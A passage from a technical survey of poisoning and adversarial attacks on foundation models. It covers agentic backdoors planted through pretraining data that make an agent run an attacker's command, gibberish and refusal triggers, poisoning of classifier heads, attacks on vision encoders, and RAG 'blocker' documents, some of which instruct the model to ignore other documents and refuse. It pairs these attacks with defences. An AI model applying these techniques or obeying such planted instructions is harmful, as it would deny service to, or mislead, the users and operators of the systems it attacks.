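*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that backdoors can persist through further training on clean data. The backdoor it tested made an AI agent run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first of three clean training stages and 92.7% after the last. The rates for models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters were 51.9% and 13.1%. With a rarer kind of trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model's rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run.

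Larger models may not always retain the effects of poison better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poison without a trigger to make models favour one company over another. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, whereas a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. A preference between two companies can come up in ordinary text, so later training may have more chances to correct it than a response to a rare phrase.

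### Who could deny service to whom

Most users of a model with a gibberish backdoor would never notice it, and someone who typed the trigger would ruin only their own conversation. An attacker could disrupt other people's conversations by planting the trigger in text that the model reads, especially in retrieval-augmented generation, where an application searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. If one of those documents contains the trigger, everyone whose question retrieves it gets gibberish instead of an answer.

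Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could protect their work with such a trigger, which would make a model useless whenever it retrieves their pages. A saboteur could place the trigger in a help page that a company's support assistant consults all day. This would cause an outage for the company, although the NIST taxonomy classes backdoors as attacks on integrity.

No such attack on a deployed model is publicly known, but a feature of Claude had a similar effect without any poisoning. Anthropic's developer documentation included a test string that made the model stop with a refusal, so that programmers could check how their applications handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a retrieved document, a tool's output or a shared chat could stop Claude from responding there. If the application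 resent the conversation with each new message, every later request also failed until someone removed the string.

A post on the blog Aphyr described putting the string in web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read them. Olejnik pointed out that a document submitted for automated assessment could contain such a string and halt the process before any checks ran. The person being assessed would then be the attacker, and would benefit from the denial of service.

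Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette. A developer could not disable a backdoor in copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. But few people could use such a backdoor, because the attacker would keep its trigger secret, whereas Anthropic had published its string.

All these experiments concern models that generate text. Souly and colleagues did not use their models as feature extractors, so they did not measure whether the trigger would spoil the features that a head relies on. Some evidence suggests it might. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, found internal signals that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with language-switching backdoors. The trigger clearly changes what happens inside the model, but a classifier built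 on its features might still be unaffected.

### Keeping the poison out and finding it afterwards

An attacker's documents have no effect unless they reach the training set, and most web text does not reach it. Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to web pages and followed them through text extraction and a standard set of filters. They estimated that only 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. They consider this feasible with automation. But their simulated comments were short and readable, and long runs of random tokens would probably get through less often.

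Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This works well against gibberish. When Graf and colleagues had a model rephrase 257 documents poisoned this way, only 1.2% still contained both the trigger and the garbled text. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the attacker would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. Backdoors taught through ordinary sentences are probably harder to remove this way, since about two thirds of the readable false claims in the same test survived.

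A fixed number also makes filtering more demanding. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the raw data. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, which is enough. It would have to catch 96% to leave only 100, the number that failed. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, and they also recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out.

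Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on good ways to inspect a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and checks whether they cause the unusual outputs and internal patterns typical of a backdoor. It works without the trigger being known in advance. But it can't scan proprietary models, so customers of a hosted model must rely on the provider's checks.

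The scanner also depends on the model's output revealing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. A gibberish backdoor with a fixed trigger should be easier to find, since the model was trained on the same phrase hundreds of times.

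Developers can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes that developers add their own poisoned examples during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. When these examples made up 1% of the training data, attacks with several kinds of trigger almost never succeeded, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same.

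An application that retrieves documents has a simpler protection against this particular attack. Gibberish is easy to recognise, so the application can check each answer's perplexity with a second model and, if the perplexity is too high, try again without the retrieved documents. The user would get a less well-informed answer, and the operator would learn which documents to examine.

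## Poisoning the classifier built on a sound extractor

A developer who has a trustworthy encoder still needs labelled examples to train the head, and an attacker may be able to add poisoned ones. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could ruin a classifier whose encoder is sound and stays frozen, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. In one test, adding 1,500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones cut accuracy from 93.03% to 59.58%. But most of that damage came from a minority of the poisoned images, which had abnormal pixel values, and removing them raised accuracy to 86.38%.

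A poisoned head harms fewer applications than a poisoned encoder. Other applications that use the same encoder keep working, unless they train on the same labelled data. The developer can also recover easily by cleaning the data and training a new head.

### The attacker's problem

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the encoder's parameters and the training procedure. The attacker can add images but cannot change the clean ones. The budget ε is the number of added images divided by the number of clean ones, so a 3% budget on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, allows 1,500 added images.

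Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned images, V a separate set of clean images and L the loss of a head with parameters W. The attacker's problem is then

maximise over P: L(W\*; V), where W\* is the W that minimises L(W; D ∪ P)

This is a nested optimisation, because the attacker has to train a head on each candidate P to measure its harm. The poisoned images affect L(W\*; V) only by changing W\*, so the attacker cannot simply adjust their pixels by following the gradient of that loss. An older attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent, uses second derivatives to estimate how W\* would shift. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 4 to 5 points at 3% poison, even with no limit on how strange the images could look.

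### How Gradient Canceling works

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) avoids the nested problem with an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first chooses a bad set of parameters, then constructs data that makes training converge to them.

To get a bad head Ŵ, the attacker trains an ordinary head, then moves its parameters in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, a single large step reduced accuracy from 89.71% to 53.15%. The attacker cannot overwrite the developer's head with Ŵ, so the attacker needs poisoned data that leads the developer's own training to Ŵ.

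Training follows the gradient of the loss and stops where the gradient is zero. At Ŵ, the clean data has a non-zero gradient, which would move the parameters back towards a good head. The attacker therefore looks for poisoned images whose gradient cancels it:

minimise over P: ½ ‖ g_D(Ŵ) + ε g_P(Ŵ) ‖²

Here g_D and g_P are the average gradients over the clean and the poisoned examples. The method suits linear heads particularly well because the usual loss has no false minima for them. If the sum is zero, no other linear head fits the mixed data better than Ŵ.

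Suppose the clean data has an average gradient of 0.02 for some parameter. If the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, their average gradient for that parameter must be −0.2. With a budget of 3%, it must be about −0.67. A smaller budget therefore requires more extreme examples. For a single example, the gradient with respect to W is

(p − y) zᵀ

where z is the list of features, p the head's predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. No entry of p − y can be larger than 1 in size, so a very large gradient requires very large features.

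There is also a minimum budget for reaching any particular bad head. Lu, Kamath and Yu derive it for two-class logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, by measuring gradients along the direction of the target parameters w. Let c be the clean data's average gradient in that direction. It is positive if making the target head more confident would raise its loss on the clean data, as happens when the head is confidently wrong about many examples. A poisoned example contributes

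−t ÷ (1 + eᵗ)

where t is the head's score for the example's label. This is never below about −0.28, whatever the example looks like. The poison can therefore cancel c only if ε is at least c/0.28. If c is 0.014, the attacker needs a budget of at least 5%, and no cleverness in designing the images can reduce it. The same bound applies to a head on a frozen encoder, with features in place of raw inputs. An attacker with a smaller budget has to settle for a less harmful head.

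### Making the images look normal

Lu and colleagues tested the attack in two settings. In the first, they pre-trained a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, then trained the head on CIFAR-10 with labels. In the second, called transfer learning, they took a larger encoder, a ResNet-50 that its developers had pre-trained with MoCo on ImageNet (over a million photographs), and trained a head for CIFAR-10.

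With 3% poison and no restrictions on the images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in the same-dataset setting and 39.35 in transfer. But the poisoned images were meaningless noise, with pixel values about 100 times larger than normal in the same-dataset setting and 290 times larger in transfer.

Lu and colleagues then limited pixel values to the range of the clean images and penalised each poisoned image for differing from the clean image it started as. The losses shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. In the 2023 experiments on handwritten digits, where the attacked model had no frozen encoder, limiting pixel values had only about halved the damage. A frozen encoder makes the attacker's task harder because the poison can influence the head only through features that the encoder already extracts.

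The feature-targeted attack tries to get around this in three stages. The attacker first obtains a bad head, as before, and then applies Gradient Canceling to the features themselves, ignoring whether any image could produce them. At 3% poison, this second stage worked almost perfectly, lowering accuracy by 36.61 points in the same-dataset setting, and the poisoned features were only slightly larger than normal ones. Finally, the attacker has to find normal-looking images that the encoder maps to those features.

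Lu and colleagues tried two methods for the final stage. In one, decoder inversion, they trained a second network to turn features back into images. To get sharp images, they also had to give this network the encoder's intermediate results for a clean image. The output then resembled the clean image so closely that much of the poison disappeared.

The more successful method was feature matching. For each poisoned feature list ζ, the program finds the clean image x₀ whose features are closest to it and then adjusts a copy x to solve

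minimise over x: (γ/2) ‖f(x) − ζ‖² + (β/2) ‖x − x₀‖²

The first term rewards images with the desired features, and the second penalises visible changes. Lu and colleagues set γ to 1 and varied β. Each poisoned image keeps the label of its clean original, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong if the change is hard to see.

The table gives the points of accuracy lost with 3% poison:

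| Attack | Same dataset | Transfer from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, no restrictions | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, normal-looking images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 33.45 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | – |

### Damage against visibility

The program alternates between a step that brings the image's features closer to ζ and a step that moves the image back towards x₀. At the initial step size, the second step moves the image about 2.4% of the way back each time when β = 0.25, and about 1% when β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows larger changes, which do more damage but are easier to see. In the same-dataset setting, pixel values stayed within the normal range at β = 0.25, but reached 3 times that range at β = 0.1 and 5.5 times at β = 0.05. People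 could easily pick out the images made with the two smaller values of β.

In transfer learning, the visible changes were concentrated in a minority of the images. At β = 0.25, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images (12.1%) had abnormally large pixel values, and at β = 0.1, 274 did (18.2%). When Lu and colleagues removed these images before training the head, the accuracy loss fell from 21.53 to 7.21 points at β = 0.25 and from 33.45 to 6.65 points at β = 0.1. At β = 0.25, then, about an eighth of the poisoned images caused two thirds of the damage. An attacker who expects a filter gains nothing by choosing β = 0.1, because the damage left after filtering is slightly smaller than at β = 0.25.

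Ordinary image files cannot store colour values above 255, so someone who uploads pictures to a website could not deliver the abnormal images intact. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The attacker would need access to the data after the developer's software has converted it to numbers for training. For an outsider, the realistic loss is therefore about 6 or 7 points on CIFAR-10, not 33.

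That is still more damage than an outsider could do to the encoder in the experiments by He and colleagues, where poisoning 5% of the pre-training images had no visible effect. But a classifier whose accuracy falls from 93% to 86% will often stay in use.

Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer test with other encoders and tasks. The last two columns give the points lost with 3% poison:

| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy (%) | Gradient Canceling, normal-looking images | Feature matching, abnormal images removed |
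|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (MoCo), CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer (MoCo), CIFAR-10 | 98.90 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| ResNet-50 (CLIP), CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo), CIFAR-100 | 79.90 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo), PatchCamelyon | 79.12 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The choice of encoder made little difference. The vision transformer, a newer type of network, had much higher clean accuracy than the others but lost nearly as much. No later paper appears to have tried feature matching on more recent encoders such as DINOv2.

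PatchCamelyon is the most worrying case because specialised tasks with little labelled data are a common reason for using a shared encoder. It contains microscope images of lymph node tissue, which the head classifies by whether they show cancer that has spread. Lu and colleagues trained the head on 5,000 images, so the attacker needed only 150 poisoned ones. Accuracy fell to about 64%, too low for any clinic to use, when guessing would give about 50%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the task is vulnerable because tissue looks so unlike ImageNet's photographs, but the test also had fewer training images and only two classes, so the cause is uncertain.

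### Why unlearnable examples did little

An attacker who controls the whole training set can make small changes to every image instead of adding a few strongly altered ones. Lu and colleagues tested this with Unlearnable Examples, a shortcut poison made for labelled training. Its noise minimises the training loss.

The attack depends on training being able to change the network's parameters. When training began from random parameters, accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. When it began from the SimCLR encoder and could change every parameter, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 68.79%. With the encoder frozen, accuracy fell only from 89.71% to 82.16%, even though the noise was now designed for that encoder. The transfer results were similar, with a loss of 7.88 points for the frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, altering all 50,000 images did about as much harm as adding 1,500 feature-matched ones.

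This is probably because a network trained from scratch can learn to detect the noise, which a frozen encoder cannot do. The noise can then affect the classifier only through features that the encoder learned for representing real pictures. One way for it to lower the loss on a cat picture is to make the picture's features more typical of a cat, and a head trained on such exaggerated features will still recognise ordinary cats.

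BAIT, the more recent poison from Li and colleagues, adds the noise intended for one class to images of another and adjusts it until the network predicts the noise's class instead of the image's. When every layer could be trained, BAIT cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet from 84.10% to 14.40%, while Unlearnable Examples cut it to 61.82%. Freezing the network's early layers weakened several older poisons, but BAIT remained fairly effective. Li and colleagues froze only one group of layers at a time, so it is unclear how BAIT would affect a fully frozen encoder.

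BAIT also requires control of nearly all the data. When 90% of the images were poisoned, the classifier reached 71.88% accuracy, higher than the 67.57% it reached when trained on only the clean 10%. So a developer with some clean images would not lower accuracy by including the poisoned ones.

### What the attacker needs to know

Feature matching requires the encoder's parameters, because the attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the features. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight encoder, as Lu and colleagues did for MoCo and CLIP. An attacker who does not know which encoder an application uses could try the few most popular ones. With a hosted encoder, the attacker would have to design the images on a substitute model and hope that they also worked on the real one. Lu and colleagues did not test whether they would.

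An attacker can also guess the training procedure fairly easily. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that Amazon's SageMaker service trains linear models on top of pre-trained image extractors. The random starting parameters of a linear head also matter little, because its training loss has no spurious local minima.

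The clean training data is harder to obtain. Gradient Canceling uses it to calculate the gradient that the poison must cancel. An attacker would have it if the developer combined a public dataset with pictures submitted by users. Otherwise, the attacker might estimate the average gradient from similar images, but the poison would then cancel the real gradient only approximately. Lu, Kamath and Yu acknowledge that the knowledge their attack assumes is not always realistic.

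Attackers with narrower aims can manage with less knowledge of the system. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who knows the type of classifier but not how it is trained, and who changes labels to alter a single prediction. Its example is a loan applicant who wants a bank's model to approve their loan. The bank's other customers would hardly notice, so this is an attack on integrity rather than availability.

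### Defences for heads

The filter that Lu and colleagues tried checked only pixel values, but developers can also look for poison among the features. Gupta and Passerone describe Deep k-NN, which measures each example's average distance from its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a lightly adapted model. An example far from its neighbours is suspicious even if the picture looks normal. This might catch feature-matched images, since they must have unusual features to mislead the head. But an attacker who knows about the filter could choose features closer to the clean ones, though the attack would then do less damage.

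Suya and colleagues explain why limiting the features is useful. They found that 3% poison raised a linear classifier's error by 2.7 points when distinguishing handwritten sixes from nines, but by 31.9 points when separating spam from legitimate mail in the Enron emails. Classifiers resisted poisoning when the two classes were far apart relative to their spread and when the attacker had little room to place extreme examples.

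A short calculation shows how this limits the damage. Suppose the loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, as the common hinge loss is. A head trained only on clean data has an average loss of 0.05, and the developer's filter rejects any example on which that head's loss would exceed 3. With 3% poison, this head's total loss is at most

0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14

Training produces the head with the lowest total loss on the mixed data, so that head's total cannot exceed 0.14 either. It therefore misclassifies at most 14% of clean examples. If the filter admitted examples with a loss of 30, the bound would be 95%, which is too weak to be useful.

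A better extractor limits the damage from poisoning by separating the classes more widely. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from several networks, including a ResNet-18 at different stages of training. They confined the poisoned features to the range of the clean ones. The better the extractor, the less the poison raised the error. Filtering is less reliable when the classes overlap. On the Enron emails, filtering reduced the error under attack only from 34.8% to 28.8%.

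Lu, Kamath and Yu tested two more general defences against Gradient Canceling. One of them, Sever, removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients. On a linear classifier for handwritten digits with 3% poison, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 22.79 points to 12.81. When the attacker kept pixel values within the normal range, Sever reduced the loss only from 11.28 points to 9.66.

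The other defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 2,000 of 3,000 classifiers vote for one class and 1,000 for another, the attacker needs at least 500 poisoned examples to change the result. This kind of guarantee is called a certificate. On the digits, with 0.8% poison and 3,000 parts, the defence cut the loss from 8.25 points to 4.21. With no attack, it lowered accuracy from 92.35% to 89.97%.

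Training thousands of heads takes a manageable amount of compute when they share a frozen encoder, but there may not be enough labelled data for all of them. The 5,000 tissue images would give each of 3,000 heads fewer than two examples. *FCert* (2024) presents the first certified defence designed for classifiers that use a foundation model's features and only a few labelled examples per class. It compares a new input's features with those examples, using a distance that a limited number of poisoned examples can shift only by a known amount. With a trimmed average, for example, a developer who has five examples of a class drops the largest and smallest distances before averaging, so one false example cannot push the result outside the range of the genuine distances. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) continues the research on such guarantees.

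Most certificates assume that the attacker chooses all the poisoned examples before training starts. This assumption fails when an operator keeps updating a model with user feedback, because an attacker can watch how the model changes and adapt the next submission. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) show how to calculate bounds on the damage from this stronger attacker and use them to design more robust training methods.

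## Altered inputs that disrupt features across many tasks

An attacker can make an encoder fail on a particular image by altering that image, even if nobody has tampered with the training of the encoder or its heads. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Most such attacks target one application and use its head to find a faint change that produces an error, such as a wrong label. When applications share an encoder, the attacker can ignore the heads and alter the image to disrupt the features they all depend on.

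In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 18 open-weight encoders from seven families, ranging in size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They also attacked the encoders inside several larger systems.

### Pushing the features away from the original

Let f be the encoder, x₀ the original image and μ the average features of a sample of ordinary images. The attacker solves

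minimise over x: cos( f(x) − μ, f(x₀) − μ ), with every |x − x₀| ≤ ε

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders produce features with a large part common to all images. The features (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1.

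The attacker's program starts from the original image and takes 50 small steps that lower the similarity. It keeps every colour value within 8/255 of the original, the same limit as in Contrastive Poisoning. In most tests, Pulfer and colleagues also fixed the overall distortion at the equivalent of a typical change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. They saved the altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, so an attacker could upload them, unlike the most damaging images in the attack on heads.

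A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a list of features, called a token, for each patch. It also computes a class token that summarises the whole image. The table shows the results when Pulfer and colleagues attacked the smallest DINOv2 encoder through either kind of token, and when they used the heads to design the attack. Segmentation labels every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

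| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Made for the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Made for the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch tokens harmed each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks transfer poorly to other tasks, but their results support this only for the segmentation attack, because the classification attack also severely degraded segmentation. The main advantage of attacking the features is therefore that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the applications.

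Ordinary distortions had little effect on the same system, which was 95.8% accurate after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% accurate after blurring. A model that stays accurate on poor-quality photographs may therefore still have no resistance to an attacker.

The attack also reduced performance on other tasks. In a search for photographs of Oxford buildings, the average precision on the easiest queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 encoder and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. CLIP's accuracy at classifying images without labelled examples fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a Google model that describes images and answers questions about them. Its caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4, but it still answered 76.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, down from 95.9%. A language model can often get such answers right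 from the question alone.

These attacks used the parameters of the encoder under attack. Images made with one encoder only occasionally fooled another, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern. Success was more likely between two sizes of the same model family, but not consistently. They acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image can defeat the attack. Many services resize every upload, so an attacker would have to allow for resizing when designing the image.

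### Systems that inherit CLIP's weaknesses

Attacks transfer much better among systems built on CLIP. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, used public CLIP encoders to attack 20 other systems without access to those systems' parameters or outputs. Eleven of them segmented images, six detected objects and three wrote captions. Two of the captioning systems also answered questions about images.

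The attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, minimises

Σₗ Σₚ cos( fₗᵖ(x), fₗᵖ(x′) )

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and fₗᵖ the features of patch p at layer l of the encoder. It treats every patch separately because the attacker doesn't know which part of the picture an application will use. The program takes 250 steps, again with a limit of 8/255, and randomly rescales the image by a factor of 0.75 to 1.25 along the way so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact size.

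Hu and colleagues made one set of images with a vision transformer and another with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The table gives a selection of the results, each on the task's usual scale, where higher is better:

| System and task | Clean images | Made with the transformer | Made with ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| FC-CLIP (ResNet-50), segmentation | 51.8 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
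| Detic, detecting unfamiliar objects | 27.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CapDec, captions | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA, captions | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, answering questions | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The version of SAN in the table uses the same type of encoder as the attacker's transformer, but FC-CLIP, CapDec and LLaVA use different ones. An attacker can therefore do considerable damage knowing only that a system is based on some version of CLIP. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the encoders were all trained to match images with text. The attack transferred much less well when they repeated it using encoders of the same design trained to classify images.

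*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* by Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) describes an attack on a transformer encoder's attention, which determines how much each patch contributes to the features of every other patch. The attack shifts attention away from the patches that originally received most of it and pushes the final features away from the originals.

At 8/255, the combined attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to zero. It also lowered the segmentation score of a system built on DINOv2 from 0.420 to 0.008 and raised the error of another that estimated distances from 0.49 to 1.46. Disrupting attention alone worked better than disrupting the final features alone on tasks that depend on spatial detail, such as segmentation, but worse on classification and on matching images with captions.

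Silva and colleagues nevertheless found little transfer, even from one CLIP encoder to another. When they made images on a CLIP transformer and used them against a CLIP convolutional network, the combined attack succeeded in only 6% to 9% of searches, judged by the top result. Patch Representation Misalignment may have transferred better because it disrupts every layer and allows for changes of scale, whereas Silva and colleagues attacked attention only in the last layer. The two studies also used different tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

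### Making every image look like the same one

An attacker may also want to choose the wrong answer. That is difficult without knowing the task, because the attacker doesn't know what labels exist. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, solve this by choosing a target image instead of a label. They train a second network, G, to produce a perturbation for any image x it receives. The training minimises

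2 ‖ f(x + G(x)) − f(x_t) ‖ + ‖ G(x) ‖

where x_t is the target image. The first term makes the altered image's features match the target's, and the second keeps the perturbation small. If the features match closely enough, any head will give both images the same label.

Lei and colleagues tested this on ten small encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different self-supervised method. They trained the generator on one of three image collections and tested it on heads for each of the three. On average, between 60.8% and 100% of altered images received the target's label, depending on the combination of collection and head. The attack also worked on a CLIP encoder, where the averages ranged from 89% to 99.7% across the three collections used to train the generator. Lei and colleagues give no figure for the pixel limit, so these rates are hard to compare with those of the other attacks.

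Transfer between encoders was fairly strong. Generators trained against one encoder succeeded on an average of 56% to 81% of images when used against the others. But all these encoders had the same architecture and training images, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between encoders from different companies.

For an operator, the effect resembles that of the failed encoder in the first section, which gave every picture identical features. When the attack succeeds on all images, a ten-class classifier is right about 10% of the time, only because some images already belong to the target's class.

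### One perturbation for many images

Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. An attack with 50 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, takes roughly 100 times as much computation as encoding the image. There is also no particular reason to expect a perturbation made for one image to work on another.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker can add to any image. To find it, the attacker solves

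maximise over δ: the average over x of d( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with every |δ| ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two lists of features. The calculation may be slow, but the attacker does it only once and can then use the pattern on images that did not exist when it was made.

A universal attack uses the same pattern on very different images, so the pattern usually has to be stronger than one calculated for a single image. Silva and colleagues compare their attack, which calculates a perturbation for each image, with an earlier universal attack on CLIP that also altered only images. With a perturbation limit of 12/255, the universal attack kept the correct caption out of the top ten results for 88.8% of images. The attack by Silva and colleagues did so for 99.3% with a limit of 2/255.

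A shared pattern is even less reliable if the attacker wants a particular answer. When Lei and colleagues replaced their generator with a single fixed pattern, the average success rate fell from almost 100% to between 9% and 76%, depending on the task. The generator makes a different perturbation for each image but needs only one quick pass. An attacker who can run software on an image stream could use it, but one who can only stick a transparent film over a camera lens would need a fixed pattern.

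### When damaged features amount to an outage

A single altered image that gets a wrong label is a failure of integrity. If the attacker uploads it, other people's images still get correct answers. Suppose that a share q of all images are altered, and that accuracy is 96.3% on ordinary images and 0.1% on altered ones, as in the strongest attack on the small DINOv2 encoder. Overall accuracy is then

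96.3 − 96.2q

per cent. If 1% of images are altered, it falls to 95.3%. The attacker would have to alter about 17% of them to bring it below 80%. Unusually expensive requests, by contrast, can overload a busy service at a share of just 1%.

The attack becomes an availability problem when it affects other people's inputs. For example, someone who compromises the software that processes uploads could add a universal perturbation to every picture. This would make the service useless to all its users, even though the encoder was undamaged and still ran at normal speed. In the NIST taxonomy, poisoning likewise counts as an availability attack when its effects are broad.

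An attacker with that much control could also delete the images or disconnect the camera, so a perturbation is useful mainly because it is hard to notice. A guard watching the video would see a normal picture while the intruder-detection system failed, and the operator might spend days looking for a fault in the model. None of these researchers tested a live camera or an upload service, where changes in lighting, compression and resizing could weaken the perturbation.

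Some systems reject images that appear too different from their training data. Pulfer and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley that alters ordinary images so that they appear this way to the encoder, and the system rejects them whatever the task. Blocking even one image is a denial of service, but a small one unless the attacker can alter many people's images.

### Blocker documents

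An attacker can affect other people's text requests by planting a document in the collection used for retrieval-augmented generation, even if the language model has no backdoor. The system uses a text encoder to find the documents whose features are closest to the question's. In many applications, outsiders can add to the collection by posting a review or editing a web page. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted "blocker" document can make the system refuse to answer a particular question.

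The first of a blocker's two parts is a copy of the question, which makes the blocker's features close to the question's. This put more than 97% of blockers among the five documents that the system retrieved. The encoder works correctly in this attack, and the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the system uses.

The second part makes the language model refuse. It starts as 50 exclamation marks, which the attacker's program improves by trial and error:

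1. The program picks one of the 50 positions at random and tries 32 different tokens there.
2. It asks the system the question with each version of the document in the collection.
3. It keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that the documents don't contain enough information.

The program repeats these steps up to 1,000 times, but it averaged 160 rounds, or about 5,000 questions to the system, for each blocker. An operator could make this considerably harder by limiting how often each user can ask questions.

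Shafran and colleagues tested the attack with two text encoders, six open-weight language models and 100 questions from each of two large collections. The blockers stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before the attack, depending on the combination tested. Llama-2-7B, which some benchmarks ranked as the safest of the models, was the most vulnerable. A model trained to refuse doubtful requests may be easier to push into refusing harmless ones.

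The blockers rarely worked on a different language model. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blockers stopped at most 13% of answers. Blockers designed against GPT-4o succeeded on one question in ten, and those designed against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on three in ten. Those samples are tiny, and all the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

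The system never retrieved a blocker for any tested question other than its target. An attacker would therefore need a blocker for every common question to disable a whole support service. This might be practical where an application asks a fixed set of questions, such as a compliance checklist. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. They describe an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues whose documents are retrieved for any question containing a chosen word, but designing those documents requires the parameters of both the encoder and the language model. If the encoder is public, the attacker would already have its parameters.

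The blockers are easy to detect because their second part is usually gibberish. Their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording each question before the system processes it cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. Without an attack, rewording made the system fail on 5% to 14% of questions but allowed it to answer a similar share that it had previously failed on.

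A simpler kind of blocker is written in normal language and contains a direct instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer. These blockers stopped up to 90% of answers in some tests. SecAlign trains a language model not to follow instructions in retrieved documents. In tests with 20 questions, it reduced the success rate to 10% or less for these blockers and 20% or less for the gibberish ones. The training may also make the model ignore some legitimate instructions.

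### What the defences cost

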